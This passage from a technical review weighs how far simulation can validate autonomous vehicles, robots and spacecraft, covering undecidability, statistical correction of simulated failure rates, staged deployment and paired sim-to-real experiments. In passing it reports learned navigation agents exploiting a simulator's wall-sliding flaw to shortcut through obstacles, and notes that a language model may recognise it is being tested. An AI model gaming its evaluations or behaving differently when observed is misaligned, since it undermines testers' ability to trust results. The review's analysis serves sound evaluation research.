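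Sifakis and Harel also doubt that a low accident rate per simulated mile is a near guarantee of safety, because nobody has explained how simulated miles relate to real ones. Testers of ordinary software can measure how much of the code their tests have run, but no comparable measure exists for the situations a car may meet. Yet they too conclude that simulation and testing are the only realistic way to validate a whole autonomous system. They expect more success with vehicles confined to a limited area, where fewer situations arise, so narrowing the conditions a vehicle is designed to handle is one practical answer to their objections.

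### What undecidability proves

Some opponents appeal to a mathematical limit on predicting programs. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose someone had such a procedure, H. They could write a program D that takes any program P and uses H to find out whether P would stop when given its own code as input. D then runs forever if P would stop, and stops if P would run forever. If D receives its own code, it must stop exactly when it does not stop. This is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

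Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to every property of what a program computes, except those that all programs have or all lack. For example, no procedure can examine an arbitrary program and always determine correctly whether it will ever give a harmful output.

These theorems concern a single method that must work for all possible programs, running with unlimited time and memory. They do not prevent engineers from establishing facts about one particular program. InnoCube's network performs a fixed amount of arithmetic each second, so its calculation certainly stops. Engineers can also determine whether a simulated satellite will exceed 20 degrees per second during its next 1,000 steps from a given starting state by running those steps. Checking every starting state might take impractically long, but that is again a problem of size, not decidability.

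Sifakis and Harel note that when the number of interacting systems has no fixed limit, undecidability seriously limits verification methods, even if each component has only finitely many states. They conclude that formally proving the global properties of autonomous systems is not feasible, which is one of their reasons for turning to simulation.

A related argument uses computational irreducibility, Stephen Wolfram's term for processes whose outcome nobody can calculate faster than by carrying out each step. If a learning system is irreducible, engineers cannot work out its behaviour from a formula and have to run it. A simulated test does run it, so irreducibility is a better argument against relying on theory alone than against simulation.

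Nor does either idea rule out statistical prediction. Testers can estimate how often a system fails without being able to foresee any particular failure. Suppose they run it in n independent situations, drawn at random from those it will meet in use, and give each run a time limit and a clear pass or fail. Let p be the true failure rate and p̂ the rate they observe. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, says that the chance of an error larger than ε is at most

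P(|p̂ − p| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

With about 18,450 runs, testers can be 95% confident that their estimate is within one percentage point of the true rate. This holds for any program, even an opaque or irreducible one.

Such an estimate is far too coarse for road deaths, and like the mileage calculations it assumes a realistic mix of situations and accurate verdicts. It also assumes that the system will behave the same way after the test, which may not be true if the system keeps learning or is a language model that recognises it is being tested. These problems are serious, but none of them follows from undecidability.

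### If all the premises held

Even if every premise of this argument held, simulation could still find faults. An engineer who sees a controller fail in simulation can try to reproduce the failure on real equipment or trace it through the software, and can discard it if it is a false alarm. But no number of passes in simulation would justify releasing the system. It might pass because the simulator omits some property of the real world, or because it learned in training to exploit a weakness in the simulator. The passes would also reveal little about decisions the testers had not sampled.

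Developers would then need real tests before releasing anything, and where those are impossible, the first use would have to serve as the test. This was tolerable for InnoCube, a small uncrewed satellite with a safety program ready to take over. It would be much harder to accept for a spacecraft carrying people.

By the same standard, though, real tests couldn't justify releasing a system either. They sample even fewer decisions than simulation does, and Turing's theorem applies to a program wherever it runs. Two objections do apply specifically to simulation. A simulator may leave out things its developers don't know about, and a learning system may exploit the simulator's errors. Both are strong reasons to test the real system before relying on simulated results. Neither requires developers to repeat every simulated run in reality, because the real tests would be meant to find where the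 simulator is wrong.

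## The case for simulation as one stage among several

A third group accepts much of what the other two argue. They think a good record in simulation can justify a small real-world trial, where a failure would do limited harm, but not the system's release. Engineers then correct the simulator where the trial's results show it was wrong, and the next trial can be larger or riskier.

### The trust gap

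Hobbs and colleagues use the term "trust gap" for the problem that makes such a procedure necessary. Autonomous spacecraft have had too little testing for people to trust them, and that lack of trust prevents extensive testing. More simulation alone will not persuade a mission manager who doubts the simulator, and the manager would already have to trust the spacecraft to approve a full test in orbit.

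Hobbs and colleagues propose building trust in the software gradually, by requiring it to meet set criteria at each stage before engineers pay for a more realistic test. The first criteria are deliberately loose, so in the cheapest simulations a controller only has to be good enough to be worth testing further. Because the later stages are expensive, the researchers would reserve hardware tests for high-risk scenarios and final designs.

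Engineers can also limit the risk by choosing what the system controls. Early experiments with learned controllers in orbit focused on turning the satellite rather than changing its path. Hobbs and colleagues suggest that turning is simpler to learn and safer to test. A satellite that points the wrong way may lose solar power or radio contact, but operators can usually manage those risks more easily than the risks of changing its path.

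Engineers can use flight results to correct the simulator, as the InnoCube team did. But Hobbs and colleagues don't expect even a corrected simulator to predict a flight exactly, because that would require knowing the satellite's precise starting state days or weeks ahead. They expect ground tests to give trends and bounds, as the ground tests before their own orbital test did. A flight result outside those bounds would therefore be evidence against the simulator, even if the mission succeeded.

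### Graded autonomy

For some systems, even the first real trial is hard to justify. In *Trustworthy Autonomy*, an Institute for Defense Analyses report, Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020) consider machines that perform many different tasks, could seriously hurt people, are unproven in the real world, and are too hard to simulate credibly. Their example is a robot that replaces a neurosurgeon. Brains differ in structure and blood supply, and a one-millimetre error in the simulated physics could determine whether a patient lives or dies.

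Hospitals face the same difficulty with human trainees. A newly qualified doctor starts with low-risk tasks while an experienced colleague stands ready to intervene. The colleague may also ask how the trainee would handle a harder case, without handing it over. As the trainee's answers and work prove sound, the hospital reduces supervision and assigns riskier tasks.

Porter and colleagues propose treating machines the same way, an approach they call "graded autonomy with limited capability fielding". Suppose an air force has an autonomous aircraft that can both gather intelligence and attack. Testers first approve it for reconnaissance only. On those flights, the aircraft also records "shadow" decisions, which are what it would have done if allowed to use its other capabilities. If evaluators find these decisions sound, they might approve electronic attacks on equipment, at first with a person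 authorising each one.

This differs from releasing a simple product and adding features later, because the riskier capability already exists in its final form and the shadow decisions come from the software that would eventually use it. The software can also stay frozen throughout. Porter and colleagues warn that if developers change it, testers may have to repeat earlier tests, including those for tasks already approved.

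Shadow decisions have an advantage over simulation because they respond to real situations, including ones that no simulator builder imagined. But they are not closed-loop tests. If the system would have turned the aircraft left but the aircraft flew straight on, nobody sees where the left turn would have led. Evaluators can load the recorded situation into a simulator and play out the alternative, but they then rely on the simulator for everything after the first decision.

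The comparison with doctors also has limits. A trainee who handles simple operations well has probably learned things that help with harder ones, whereas a network's skill at reconnaissance may be a poor guide to its judgement in an attack. Shadow decisions reduce this problem because they test the harder skill directly. But Porter and colleagues propose the method without testing it, so their report cannot show how reliably good shadow decisions predict good conduct once the machine can act on its decisions.

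### The UN rules for driverless vehicles

In June 2026 the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, which follow the staged approach. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must use simulation, track tests and real-world trials to show that their design is robust and obeys traffic law. They must also have an audited system for managing safety throughout the vehicle's life, and must monitor and report its performance after release.

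The proposal that UNECE put to the vote calls the three kinds of test "multi-pillar validation". It also requires a safety case, a documented argument that the system can safely do all the driving. Each pillar can make up for a weakness in another. Road trials, for example, include unscripted events. The audit examines how the company finds and repairs faults, which matters for future software versions.

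Monitoring after release can supply evidence that no earlier test could. UN News reports that an automated vehicle must drive at least as well as a competent human. Kalra and Paddock calculated that testing this standard for deaths takes about 275 million miles without a fatality. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, citing the International Energy Agency, puts private robotaxi fleets in China and the United States at 8,000 vehicles in 2025. If 8,000 vehicles drove day and night at 25 miles per hour, they would cover 275 million miles in about 57 days. Real fleets drive less than that, and several companies run different software, so one company's miles are not evidence about another's cars.

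The rules exist in two versions because the countries involved are split between two treaties. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulations, lists one version as number 185, under a 1958 agreement whose members accept one another's approvals. The other is under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the American road-safety regulator, explains that each of these countries must still bring the rules into its own law, but may decline if it gives its reasons in writing. UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month, but in the AFP report carried by The Korea Herald, the secretary of the working party that drafted them said he expected January 2027.

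How much weight to give each pillar is still a matter of judgement. A proposal submitted to UNECE shortly before the vote would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of every simulation toolchain. GlobalAutoRegs describes a UN workshop on using virtual tests as an optional alternative to physical ones in vehicle regulations generally. The workshop's unresolved questions included how to set levels of credibility and how to allow for uncertainty.

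### Correcting a simulated failure rate

Statistics can answer part of that question for a failure rate. Suppose testers have a large number of simulated runs and a small number of paired tests. For each pair, let r be 1 if the system failed in reality and 0 if it passed, and let s be the same for the simulation. Then

corrected failure rate = simulated failure rate + average of (r − s) over the paired tests

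This is the simplest form of prediction-powered inference, a method for combining many easily obtained predictions with a few trustworthy measurements. Astronomers can use it when a program has classified a very large number of galaxies and people have checked a sample. Here the simulator supplies the predictions and the real tests the measurements.

The second term estimates the simulator's average error, so adding it removes that error. If testers draw all the scenarios at random from the same population, the corrected rate is right on average however bad the simulator is. A bad simulator makes the answer imprecise instead. With n paired tests, N additional simulated runs and a simulated failure rate q, the standard error (the typical size of the remaining error) is

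√( variance of (r − s) / n + q(1 − q) / N )

Consider two simulators. Each has a failure rate of 4% in 10,000 runs, and testers carry out 100 paired tests with each.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Failed only in reality | 6 | 1 |
| Failed only in simulation | 2 | 0 |
| Failed in both | 3 | 5 |
| Corrected failure rate | 8% | 5% |
| Standard error | 2.8 points | 1.0 point |
| Failure rate from the real tests alone | 9% | 6% |
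| Standard error from the real tests alone | 2.9 points | 2.4 points |

In case A, r − s is 1 in six tests, −1 in two and 0 in the other 92, so the average is 0.04 and the corrected rate is 4% + 4% = 8%. The variance of r − s is 0.08 − 0.04² = 0.0784. Dividing by 100 gives 0.000784, and the 10,000 simulated runs add only 0.000004. The standard error is the square root of the total, 0.028, or 2.8 points. With nine failures in 100, the real tests alone have a standard error of √(0.09 × 0.91 / 100), or 2.9 points. The 10,000 simulated runs therefore add about as much precision as four more real tests. A million runs would add hardly any more, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the paired tests.

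In case B the two verdicts differ only once. The correction is one point and the variance of r − s is 0.0099, so the standard error falls to 1.0 point. With real tests alone, the testers would need about 550 to reach the same standard error, roughly 5.5 times as many as they ran.

A simulator's usefulness depends on how often it agrees with the real system in individual scenarios. A third simulator might fail in 9% of runs, the same rate as the real system, but never in the same scenarios. Its overall rate would be correct and the average correction would be zero, but with 100 paired tests the standard error would be more than 4 percentage points, which is larger than it would be using the real tests alone. As a rough rule for uncommon failures, simulated runs help only if the paired tests produce fewer disagreements than real failures. Case A barely qualifies, with eight disagreements and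 nine real failures.

Case B may be less precise than it looks, because its apparent precision rests on a single disagreement. If the verdicts differed in 3% of scenarios, 100 paired tests would produce at most one disagreement about 19% of the time. Testers who rely on so few disagreements need a method that allows for small samples, not just a standard error.

### A robot arm and 120 objects

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) used such a method to test a real robot arm that picks things up and puts them down. They gathered about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and built a simulated copy of each from a photograph. They also simulated the arm, cameras, table and background. They scored each attempt from 0 (failing to grasp the object) to 1 (complete success).

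Their first controller had learned from 200 demonstrations of putting a tomato on a plate, and they wanted to see how well it handled other objects. They repeatedly drew 60 objects at random for paired real and simulated tests, and added up to 700 simulated objects from a public collection. The correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. Using the simulated scores narrowed the 90% confidence interval for the average real score from a width of 0.187 to 0.16. Matching that width with real tests alone would have taken more real trials, so the simulator in effect saved over 25% of the real-world testing.

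The second controller was a general-purpose network further trained on seven objects. Across four starting positions, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving was over 20%. When the researchers dropped the hardest position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the saving disappeared, although the robot, the network and the simulator had not changed. The simulator's results showed which positions were hard, but they did not predict the small differences in the real arm's performance among the easier ones. A simulator that is useful for testing one claim may therefore be useless for testing a narrower claim about the same machine.

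Badithela and colleagues also tried to make the simulated and real results agree. Because the first controller's choices were partly random, they used the same random seed in simulation and in the real world. For each real attempt, they averaged 20 simulated attempts from slightly different positions. Without steps like these, chance alone can make a real and a simulated attempt come out differently.

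The results from Badithela and colleagues are probably closer to case A than to case B, meaning that simulation is useful but far from replacing most real tests. The statistical guarantee also requires the real and the additional simulated scenarios to come from the same population. They had to approximate this because nobody has thousands of real objects with matching digital copies. They removed simulated objects that had no counterpart among the real ones, but a toy tomato and a downloaded model of a tomato may still differ in ways that affect the grip.

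### Scenarios nobody can safely pair

The correction covers only scenarios that testers can run in reality. Testers won't drive a car at a real child to check a simulator's result, so the most dangerous scenarios often have no real test to compare against. If testers leave these scenarios out, the corrected rate applies only to the safer ones that remain.

*SimVerity* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents that control household devices. Such an agent could make a dangerous error by reporting that a heater is off while it is still on. The team could not responsibly test this with real burners, so they tested the same kind of error with lights. All 240 trials passed in the simulator, but a camera pointed at the real lights recorded 42 failures, each lasting less than a second. In one set of five trials, an agent switched a light off and checked it a tenth of a second later. The simulated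 light was off every time, but the real one was still on in all five.

The simulator predicted success in every trial, so its results could not help identify which real trials would fail. The formula would return a failure rate of 42 in 240, or 17.5%, the same as the real tests alone. A second simulator did not help either, because it agreed with the first on every case that both covered. Only the physical measurements exposed the errors that the two simulators shared.

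Zhan and colleagues went somewhat beyond the cases they had measured. They recorded how often the simulator's passes proved wrong for each type of check and each direction of switching, then fixed these rates before further tests. The rates helped to predict failures in an arrangement they had not yet measured physically, in which a door sensor switched on a lamp. In all 11 test sessions, the predictions beat a baseline that ignored these distinctions. This supports some inference from harmless cases to similar ones. But the new arrangement still involved a lamp, so the tests do not show whether the same rates would hold for a heater.

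Rare failures cause a second difficulty, even where pairing is safe. If simulated and real results agree in all 100 paired tests, testers can be 95% confident only that the simulator misses real failures in less than about 3% of scenarios. To show with the same confidence that it misses no more than one fatal crash per 100 million miles, they would need about 300 million miles of paired driving without a miss. The correction can reduce the number of real tests needed when failures are fairly common, but when failures are rare it still requires the enormous real-world mileage that simulation was meant to avoid.

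### Risk to the public

Staged release also exposes people to a system whose safety is still in question. A company testing a car cannot ask every pedestrian for consent, as a hospital can ask a patient before a trainee operates. Supervision also offers less protection in a car than in an operating room, because a driver who has watched the car behave well for hours may not react within a second. The Uber car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 had a human driver on board. Porter and colleagues accept a human supervisor as a substitute for automatic safeguards only where a person can meaningfully oversee the task.

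Supporters can reply that small stages keep the expected harm small. If 50 cars drove day and night for 30 days at an average of 25 miles per hour, they would cover 900,000 miles. Even if they were ten times as deadly as human drivers, the expected number of deaths would be about 0.1. Refusing all such trials also does harm if the cars would eventually prove safer than the drivers they replace.

But a stage too small to do much harm also provides little evidence of how harmful the cars are. Those 50 cars would have about a 91% chance of finishing the month without a death, so a clean record would barely distinguish them from safe ones. Developers who then put 5,000 cars on the road could not claim the first month had shown that the cars were no deadlier than human drivers.

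Less serious events are more common, so they give earlier warning. If the same 50 cars caused reported injuries at ten times the human rate, they would cause about seven in the month, and the chance of seeing none would be about one in a thousand. A regulator could require a good injury record before allowing a larger fleet. This would stop a car that is dangerous in general, but not necessarily one that avoids everyday collisions but fails in the unusual situations where people die.

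## Evidence from vehicles and robots

The three positions disagree partly about how often a verdict reached in simulation holds on the physical machine. For cars, researchers have studied the reality gap extensively but have rarely compared verdicts from simulation with those from real driving. Lambertenghi and colleagues searched 4,195 publications and selected 235 peer-reviewed studies that measure the gap or try to reduce it. About 76% try to reduce it, and 94% report some kind of validation or measurement. But only eight report pass or failure rates or how often a person had to take over, and 26 report collision rates.

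Most of the studies measure something that comes before the test verdict, with 107 examining sensor readings and the objects that the software recognises, and 96 comparing driving behaviour such as speed and path. Others measure the car's physical response or safety outcomes. Only 61 studies report more than one of these four kinds of measurement, and three report all four. Research on robots in general also focuses more on simulation than on real-world testing. Of the 59 papers that Chur and colleagues classed as mainly about the test environment, 43 concern simulation and 13 real-world testing.

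### Realistic images and test verdicts

Many of the studies try to make simulated camera images more realistic. This corrects a wrong test result only if unrealistic images caused the error. Suppose a simulated car approaches a dummy pedestrian at 50 kilometres per hour and stops one metre short. If the software recognises the dummy at the same distance in more realistic images, the result stays the same.

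A small error in brake timing can matter much more than an error in the images. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car covers 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second. If the real brakes respond a tenth of a second later than the simulated ones, the real car can hit the dummy, however good the simulated images were. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore want researchers to trace how each discrepancy affects the car's behaviour and, through it, the test result. They also want researchers to publish the full table of simulated and real passes and failures.

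### A pedestrian on a test track

An early experiment of this kind used a full-size driverless car. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) scanned part of a California test site and built a detailed virtual copy of it. In their scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses and hesitates partway. They varied when the pedestrian set off, how far the pedestrian walked before hesitating, and how long the hesitation lasted.

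A program sampled combinations of these three values, simulated each one and sorted the results into safe and unsafe. The team then repeated representative cases of both kinds on the track with the real car and a dummy. Of the cases that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were also unsafe on the track, and in one the car hit the dummy. Of the cases that were safe in simulation, 93.3% were also safe on the track, and the other 6.7% were failures that the simulation had missed. These percentages may be imprecise, because they could come from as few as 8 unsafe and 15 safe cases.

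The importance of a 6.7% false-confidence rate depends on how many scenarios pass in simulation. Suppose a developer simulates 1,000 scenarios and 990 pass. If the same rates applied, about 66 of those passes would be failures in reality, and about six of the ten simulated failures would be genuine. The simulation would have missed more than 90% of the real failures. The actual share missed would probably be lower, because a car passes many ordinary scenarios with a wide margin. Still, developers need a false-confidence rate for the mix of scenarios they run.

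### A small car and its virtual twin

*Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021) gives enough detail to fill in most of such a table. The researchers used a car one-sixteenth of full size, an 11-metre indoor track and a virtual copy of both. Three neural networks of different designs each steered the car from its camera images. While the car was moving, the researchers disturbed these images with 19 effects, such as blur, fog and altered brightness, each at five strengths. The car drove one simulated lap and one real lap in each of the 285 resulting configurations. A lap counts as a failure here if the car left the track, even briefly.

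| | Passed in reality | Failed in reality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed in simulation | 61 | 25 | 86 |
| Failed in simulation | 18 | 181 | 199 |
| Total | 79 | 206 | 285 |

Stocco and colleagues give the real outcomes of the simulated passes, and the bottom row, for failures, is calculated from their totals. They report the number of simulated passes as both 86 and 88, so some of the counts may be off by a few. The simulated and real verdicts agree in 85% of configurations. Of the 86 simulated passes, 25 (29%) gave false confidence, meaning the real test failed. Of the 199 simulated failures, 18 (9%) were false alarms, meaning the real test passed. The simulation missed 25 of the 206 real failures, or 12%.

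A simulator that matched reality this often would reduce the number of real tests needed by about a quarter if its results were corrected using paired tests, as described earlier. Badithela and colleagues found a similar reduction with their first robot controller.

Some of the disagreement between the virtual and physical cars may come from differences in their networks rather than from the simulator. The researchers trained each network design twice, once on images from the simulator and once on images from the real track, so the two cars ran different trained networks.

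In undisturbed driving, the networks' steering commands did not differ statistically significantly between simulation and reality, but the cars' paths did. Stocco and colleagues suggest that noisier images and the delay between a command and the wheels' response may explain the difference in paths. If they had compared only the networks' outputs, they would have concluded that the simulation matched reality well.

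The simulator also erred in different directions on different tests. In a separate set of 36 configurations, the researchers altered the camera images with an adversarial pattern, a set of small changes calculated to push the steering to one side. They applied it either throughout the lap or only near a curve. The real car never did worse than the simulated one, and 10 of the 32 simulated failures did not occur on the real car, probably because variation in real images disrupted the pattern. But the same simulator understated the problems caused by blur and brightness. Engineers who want a simulator that errs on the side of caution therefore have to check whether it overstates or understates failures for each type of test.

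The researchers also found a way to choose which simulated passes to check on the real car. They ran the network repeatedly on the same image with random parts of the network switched off, and treated a wide spread of answers as a sign of uncertainty. Testing only the passes with above-median uncertainty would have taken 42 real runs instead of 86 and exposed 21 of the 25 hidden failures. Four of the 44 untested passes (9%) would have failed in reality, compared with 25 of all 86 passes (29%). The method is useful for choosing tests, but 9% is still a high failure rate for approving a car.

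### Repeated runs and second simulators

Simulated and real verdicts can disagree by chance even if the simulator is perfect. Suppose the car fails a certain scenario with probability p each time it is run. One simulated run and one independent real run will then disagree with probability

2p(1 − p)

If a test has probability p of failing on each run, two independent runs will disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 18% when p is 10% and 50% when p is 50%. Testers therefore need to repeat runs within each environment to find out how much disagreement to expect. Fremont and colleagues found that repeated simulations of the same case varied because the car's software did not behave identically each time, but this variation was smaller than the difference between simulation and track.

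Stocco and colleagues ran each disturbed configuration only once per environment. If each lap had an 8% chance of an unusual outcome, even a perfect simulator would have produced about as many disagreements as they found. Chance probably explains fewer of the disagreements, since each network had completed 50 undisturbed laps in a row without leaving the track. Repeating some of the disturbed laps would have shown how many were due to chance.

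Lambertenghi and colleagues note that different simulators can also give different results for the same driving system. Disagreement is a useful warning, because at least one simulator must be wrong about the real car. Agreement is weaker evidence. In the household study by Zhan and colleagues, the two simulators never contradicted each other. On 160 trials with the real lights, 18.75% of the first simulator's passes were failures on camera, compared with 17.5% when both simulators had to give a pass, but the lower rate came entirely from excluding the quarter of trials for which the second simulator gave no result. That simulator updates only ten times a second, which is too slow for the fastest checks.

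### What counts as a pass

The household study also shows how much the result depends on the definition of success. Zhan and colleagues compared the first simulator's 240 passes with four different checks on the real system, including the camera check described earlier:

| Check on the real system | Failures in 240 trials |
|---|---|
| The change was complete when the command returned | 240 |
| The software reported the new state when the agent checked | 20 |
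| A camera saw the new state when the agent checked | 42 |
| The light eventually settled in the new state | 0 |

The simulator was always wrong at the first check but always right by the last. A homeowner may only care whether the light eventually goes off, but an agent that reads the state too early may act on false information. A single figure for "success in simulation" would hide the difference between early and late checks.

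The rates also depended on the equipment. At two other sites, 200 trials produced no failures of completion, reported state or settled state. The lighting controls there updated the reported state only after the device confirmed the change, so the software could not report it too early. The cameras at those sites could not time events precisely enough to show what the lights did in the first fraction of a second.

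Physical measurements need checking too. Zhan and colleagues checked that each camera could distinguish a light that was on from one that was off, and they discarded sessions in which daylight or dusk made this impossible. They also allowed a third verdict, "abstain", for trials without reliable evidence, so that missing data would not count as agreement.

Live agents posed another problem, because a paired test only works if the agent does the same thing in both environments. Two agent programs followed the planned scenario in only 52% to 88% of runs, though one of them followed it in every run when the researchers changed the model and the service that ran it. Under controlled lighting, a simple table of each device's measured delays predicted failures better than the researchers' own, more elaborate method in seven of eight sessions.

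### Ranking navigation robots

Developers often want to know only which of several systems is better. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) tested whether the systems that do better in simulation also do better in reality, for robots that have to reach a point in an unfamiliar room. They scanned a laboratory containing obstacles to make a virtual replica, and ran nine navigation models in both.

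With the simulator settings from a recent research competition, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18. The correlation was higher, at 0.603, for a measure that also rewarded short routes, but simulated scores on that measure still put 9 of the 36 pairs of models in the wrong order. The competition's winner might therefore not have won with real robots.

The main cause was a flaw in how the simulator handled collisions. A virtual robot that hit a wall slid along it, while the real robot stopped. Some of the networks had learned to use the sliding to take shortcuts through obstacles. Maloney and colleagues had corrected their robotic fish's exploit before the fish went into the water, but here the exploit misled people about how a physical robot would behave. *Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2020) notes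 that many physics simulators allow sliding by default. Its experiments were run with sliding turned off.

Changing a few settings raised the correlation for success from 0.18 to 0.844 and reduced the number of wrongly ordered pairs from nine to five. Kadian and colleagues chose those settings to maximise the correlation, so the simulator may do less well with models outside the original nine. With only nine models, the 95% confidence interval is also wide, running from about 0.4 to 0.97 by the usual approximation. Even so, the simulator improved greatly once real tests had exposed the flaw.

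### Learned world models

Some recent simulators are neural networks called world models, which predict the next frames of video from the current frames and the robot's next action. The robot's controller can then act inside the generated video, and another model checks whether it completed the task. Engineers do not have to model every object and surface by hand, but the world model may generate events that could not happen in reality.

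In *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) found that the world model preserved the relative ranking of robot controllers. It reproduced the robot arm's movements well, but realistic contact with objects remained difficult. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88 between predicted and real success rates, based on 20 real and 50 simulated attempts for each controller. If the true success rate is 50%, an estimate from 20 attempts has a standard error of 11 percentage points, so the real rates are also rough.

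*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a still higher correlation, 0.983, from a comparison of six general-purpose controllers over 90 matched sessions each. However, the world model was given the first image of each session and the controller's sequence of actions, and had to predict what those actions would do. The controller never responded to the generated video, so this was not a closed-loop test, and an early error in the video could not change the controller's later actions. If the actions come from real sessions, someone also has to run the robot before the world model can predict the outcome.

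World models also tend to make tasks look too easy. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) found this in both of the models it compared, using three controllers and three tasks. *DreamTrue* (2026) describes generated videos in which a robot completes a task after a grasp that should have missed. For the existing models it tested, the relationship was roughly

predicted success rate = 0.919 × reference success rate + 0.087

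A controller that succeeds 90% of the time would appear to succeed about 91% of the time, but one that succeeds 10% of the time would appear to succeed about 18%. The error is greatest for the worst controllers, which a safety test most needs to identify. One possible cause is a shortage of failed attempts in the training data. The learned simulator that Singh audited had a similar problem, because its training recording contained no falls.

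*DreamTrue* reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, but this error was measured against a conventional simulator, so the result does not establish its accuracy for a real robot. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) adds that good agreement depends on which controllers the researchers test. A world model tuned on familiar controllers may misrank one that reaches new situations or exploits an error in the model, which could mislead developers who use the model to choose between new designs.

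### Simulated road users

None of these experiments had to reproduce the reactions of other drivers. The small car drove alone on its track. The pedestrian in the full-size test followed a script both in simulation and on the track, so the researchers never had to predict what a frightened person would do. The results therefore provide little evidence about how well a simulation can reproduce human reactions, which may be the hardest part of traffic to simulate.

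*Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) reports that popular simulators usually control other vehicles with simple rules or replay the recorded movements of real ones. Rules can reproduce the general flow of traffic but not the full variety of individual drivers. Replayed vehicles cannot react to the car under test.

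Suppose a recording shows a car travelling at 15 metres per second with another car 20 metres behind it at the same speed. Engineers replace the front car with the one they want to test, which slows to 10 metres per second. The replayed car behind keeps its recorded speed, closes the gap at 5 metres per second and hits the test car about four seconds later. A human driver would almost certainly have braked, so the collision is a false alarm.

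Replay can also give false confidence. Suppose the recorded car signalled and edged into the next lane, and another driver made room for it. If the test car changes lanes without signalling, the replayed driver still makes room, though a real driver might not.

Learned traffic is meant to solve this by reacting. In its simplest form, called behaviour cloning, a network sees a set of recorded situations s₁ to s_N and the action a that a human driver took in each. Training adjusts the network π to make its average error small:

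average error = (1/N) × Σ ℓ(π(sᵢ), aᵢ)

where ℓ measures the difference between the network's action and the human's. The formula covers only situations in the recordings. If the test car does something that human drivers rarely do, such as stopping dead in a clear lane, the network has few examples of how others respond. It may brake too late, or brake with superhuman speed and hide a dangerous manoeuvre. Each wrong response also changes the next situation, which can take the simulated traffic still further from anything in the recordings.

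Checking these reactions is difficult because a recording contains only what happened. Engineers can use it to check whether simulated drivers behave realistically when the test car repeats the recorded manoeuvre, but not whether they react as the same people would have if the car had braked. Rahmani and colleagues call this second property counterfactual validity and list it among the requirements that earlier surveys of the field had neglected. Engineers could compare learned traffic with new recordings of people driving near automated cars, which would include some of the unusual behaviour, but they would still have few recordings of the near-crashes that matter most.

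### Rankings, failures and absolute rates

The evidence most strongly supports using simulation to rank systems, because errors that affect every system equally do not change the order. If three robots succeed 20%, 50% and 80% of the time, and a simulator adds ten percentage points to each, the order is right and the correlation is perfect even though every rate is wrong. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey, finds that predicted success rates do not always match real ones but still help developers compare controllers.

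A simulator's ranking is unreliable when an error helps some systems more than others, as wall sliding did, or when the systems are too similar. Even a correct ranking does not show that the best system is good enough. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) therefore calls for a world model that preserves success rates and the pattern of risks as well as the ranking.

Simulation is also good at finding failures worth checking. On the full-size test track, cases that failed in simulation were about nine times as likely to be unsafe as cases that passed. For the small car, the real failure rate was 91% after a simulated failure and 29% after a simulated pass. A false alarm leads to one unnecessary real test, which is usually worth accepting to find a genuine fault. But confirming simulated failures does not measure how many real failures the simulator missed.

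Absolute failure rates transfer least reliably, even when they appear to match. The small car failed 70% of its disturbed laps in simulation and 72% in reality, but this close agreement depended on the mix of disturbances. It failed 60% of laps in simulation and 84% in reality when brightness, contrast or colour was altered, and 33% in simulation and 22% in reality when image resolution was degraded. With a different mix, simulation could have underestimated the real failure rate by more than 20 percentage points. These failures were common enough to measure in a few hundred laps. For fatal crashes, a developer would have to establish a rate millions of times lower, and none of these paired experiments was large enough to check one.

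## Evidence from spacecraft

For many spacecraft, the first full test in the real environment is the mission itself. Engineers cannot test a lander in an icy moon's gravity, cold and surface conditions all at once until it lands there. If it fails, nobody can repair it, and a second attempt may be decades away.

Some of the evidence from space is also easier to interpret, because a satellite has no pedestrians or drivers around it and physicists have known the equations for its motion for centuries. When a real satellite behaves differently from a simulated one, engineers can look for the cause in the machine, its software or its surroundings, without wondering whether they misjudged how people would react.

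### Known equations and unknown ground

Simulation works best for a coasting spacecraft. Bell and D'Amico (2025), in *Event-Driven Simulation for Rapid Iterative Development of Distributed Space Flight Software*, note that continuous equations describe this motion well. Communication delay is also easy to calculate, since radio signals travel at the speed of light. A command to a spacecraft one billion kilometres away takes about 56 minutes to arrive.

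It is harder to simulate the flight software together with the motion. An orbit may last 90 minutes, while a thruster may fire for only a few milliseconds. A simulator that advanced one millisecond at a time would need 5.4 million steps per orbit, but one with longer steps could miss the firing. Bell and D'Amico's simulator moves from one event to the next. If x is the state of the spacecraft and Δt is the time until the next event e, each step is

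x′ = f(x, Δt), then x_new = g(x′, e)

where f calculates the motion up to the event and g applies the sudden change, such as a valve opening. The simulator runs the compiled flight software and also models limited memory and unreliable radio links.

Even orbital motion is uncertain around bodies that nobody has studied closely. *Modeling Considerations for Developing Deep Space Autonomous Spacecraft and Simulators* (Agia, Casadesus Vila and colleagues, 2024) points out that the rotation and physical properties of asteroids are often poorly known, and that their irregular shapes produce weak, uneven gravity. Small errors accumulate over time, so if a simulator omitted a constant acceleration of one millionth of a metre per second squared, its prediction of the spacecraft's position would be off by about 3.7 kilometres after a day.

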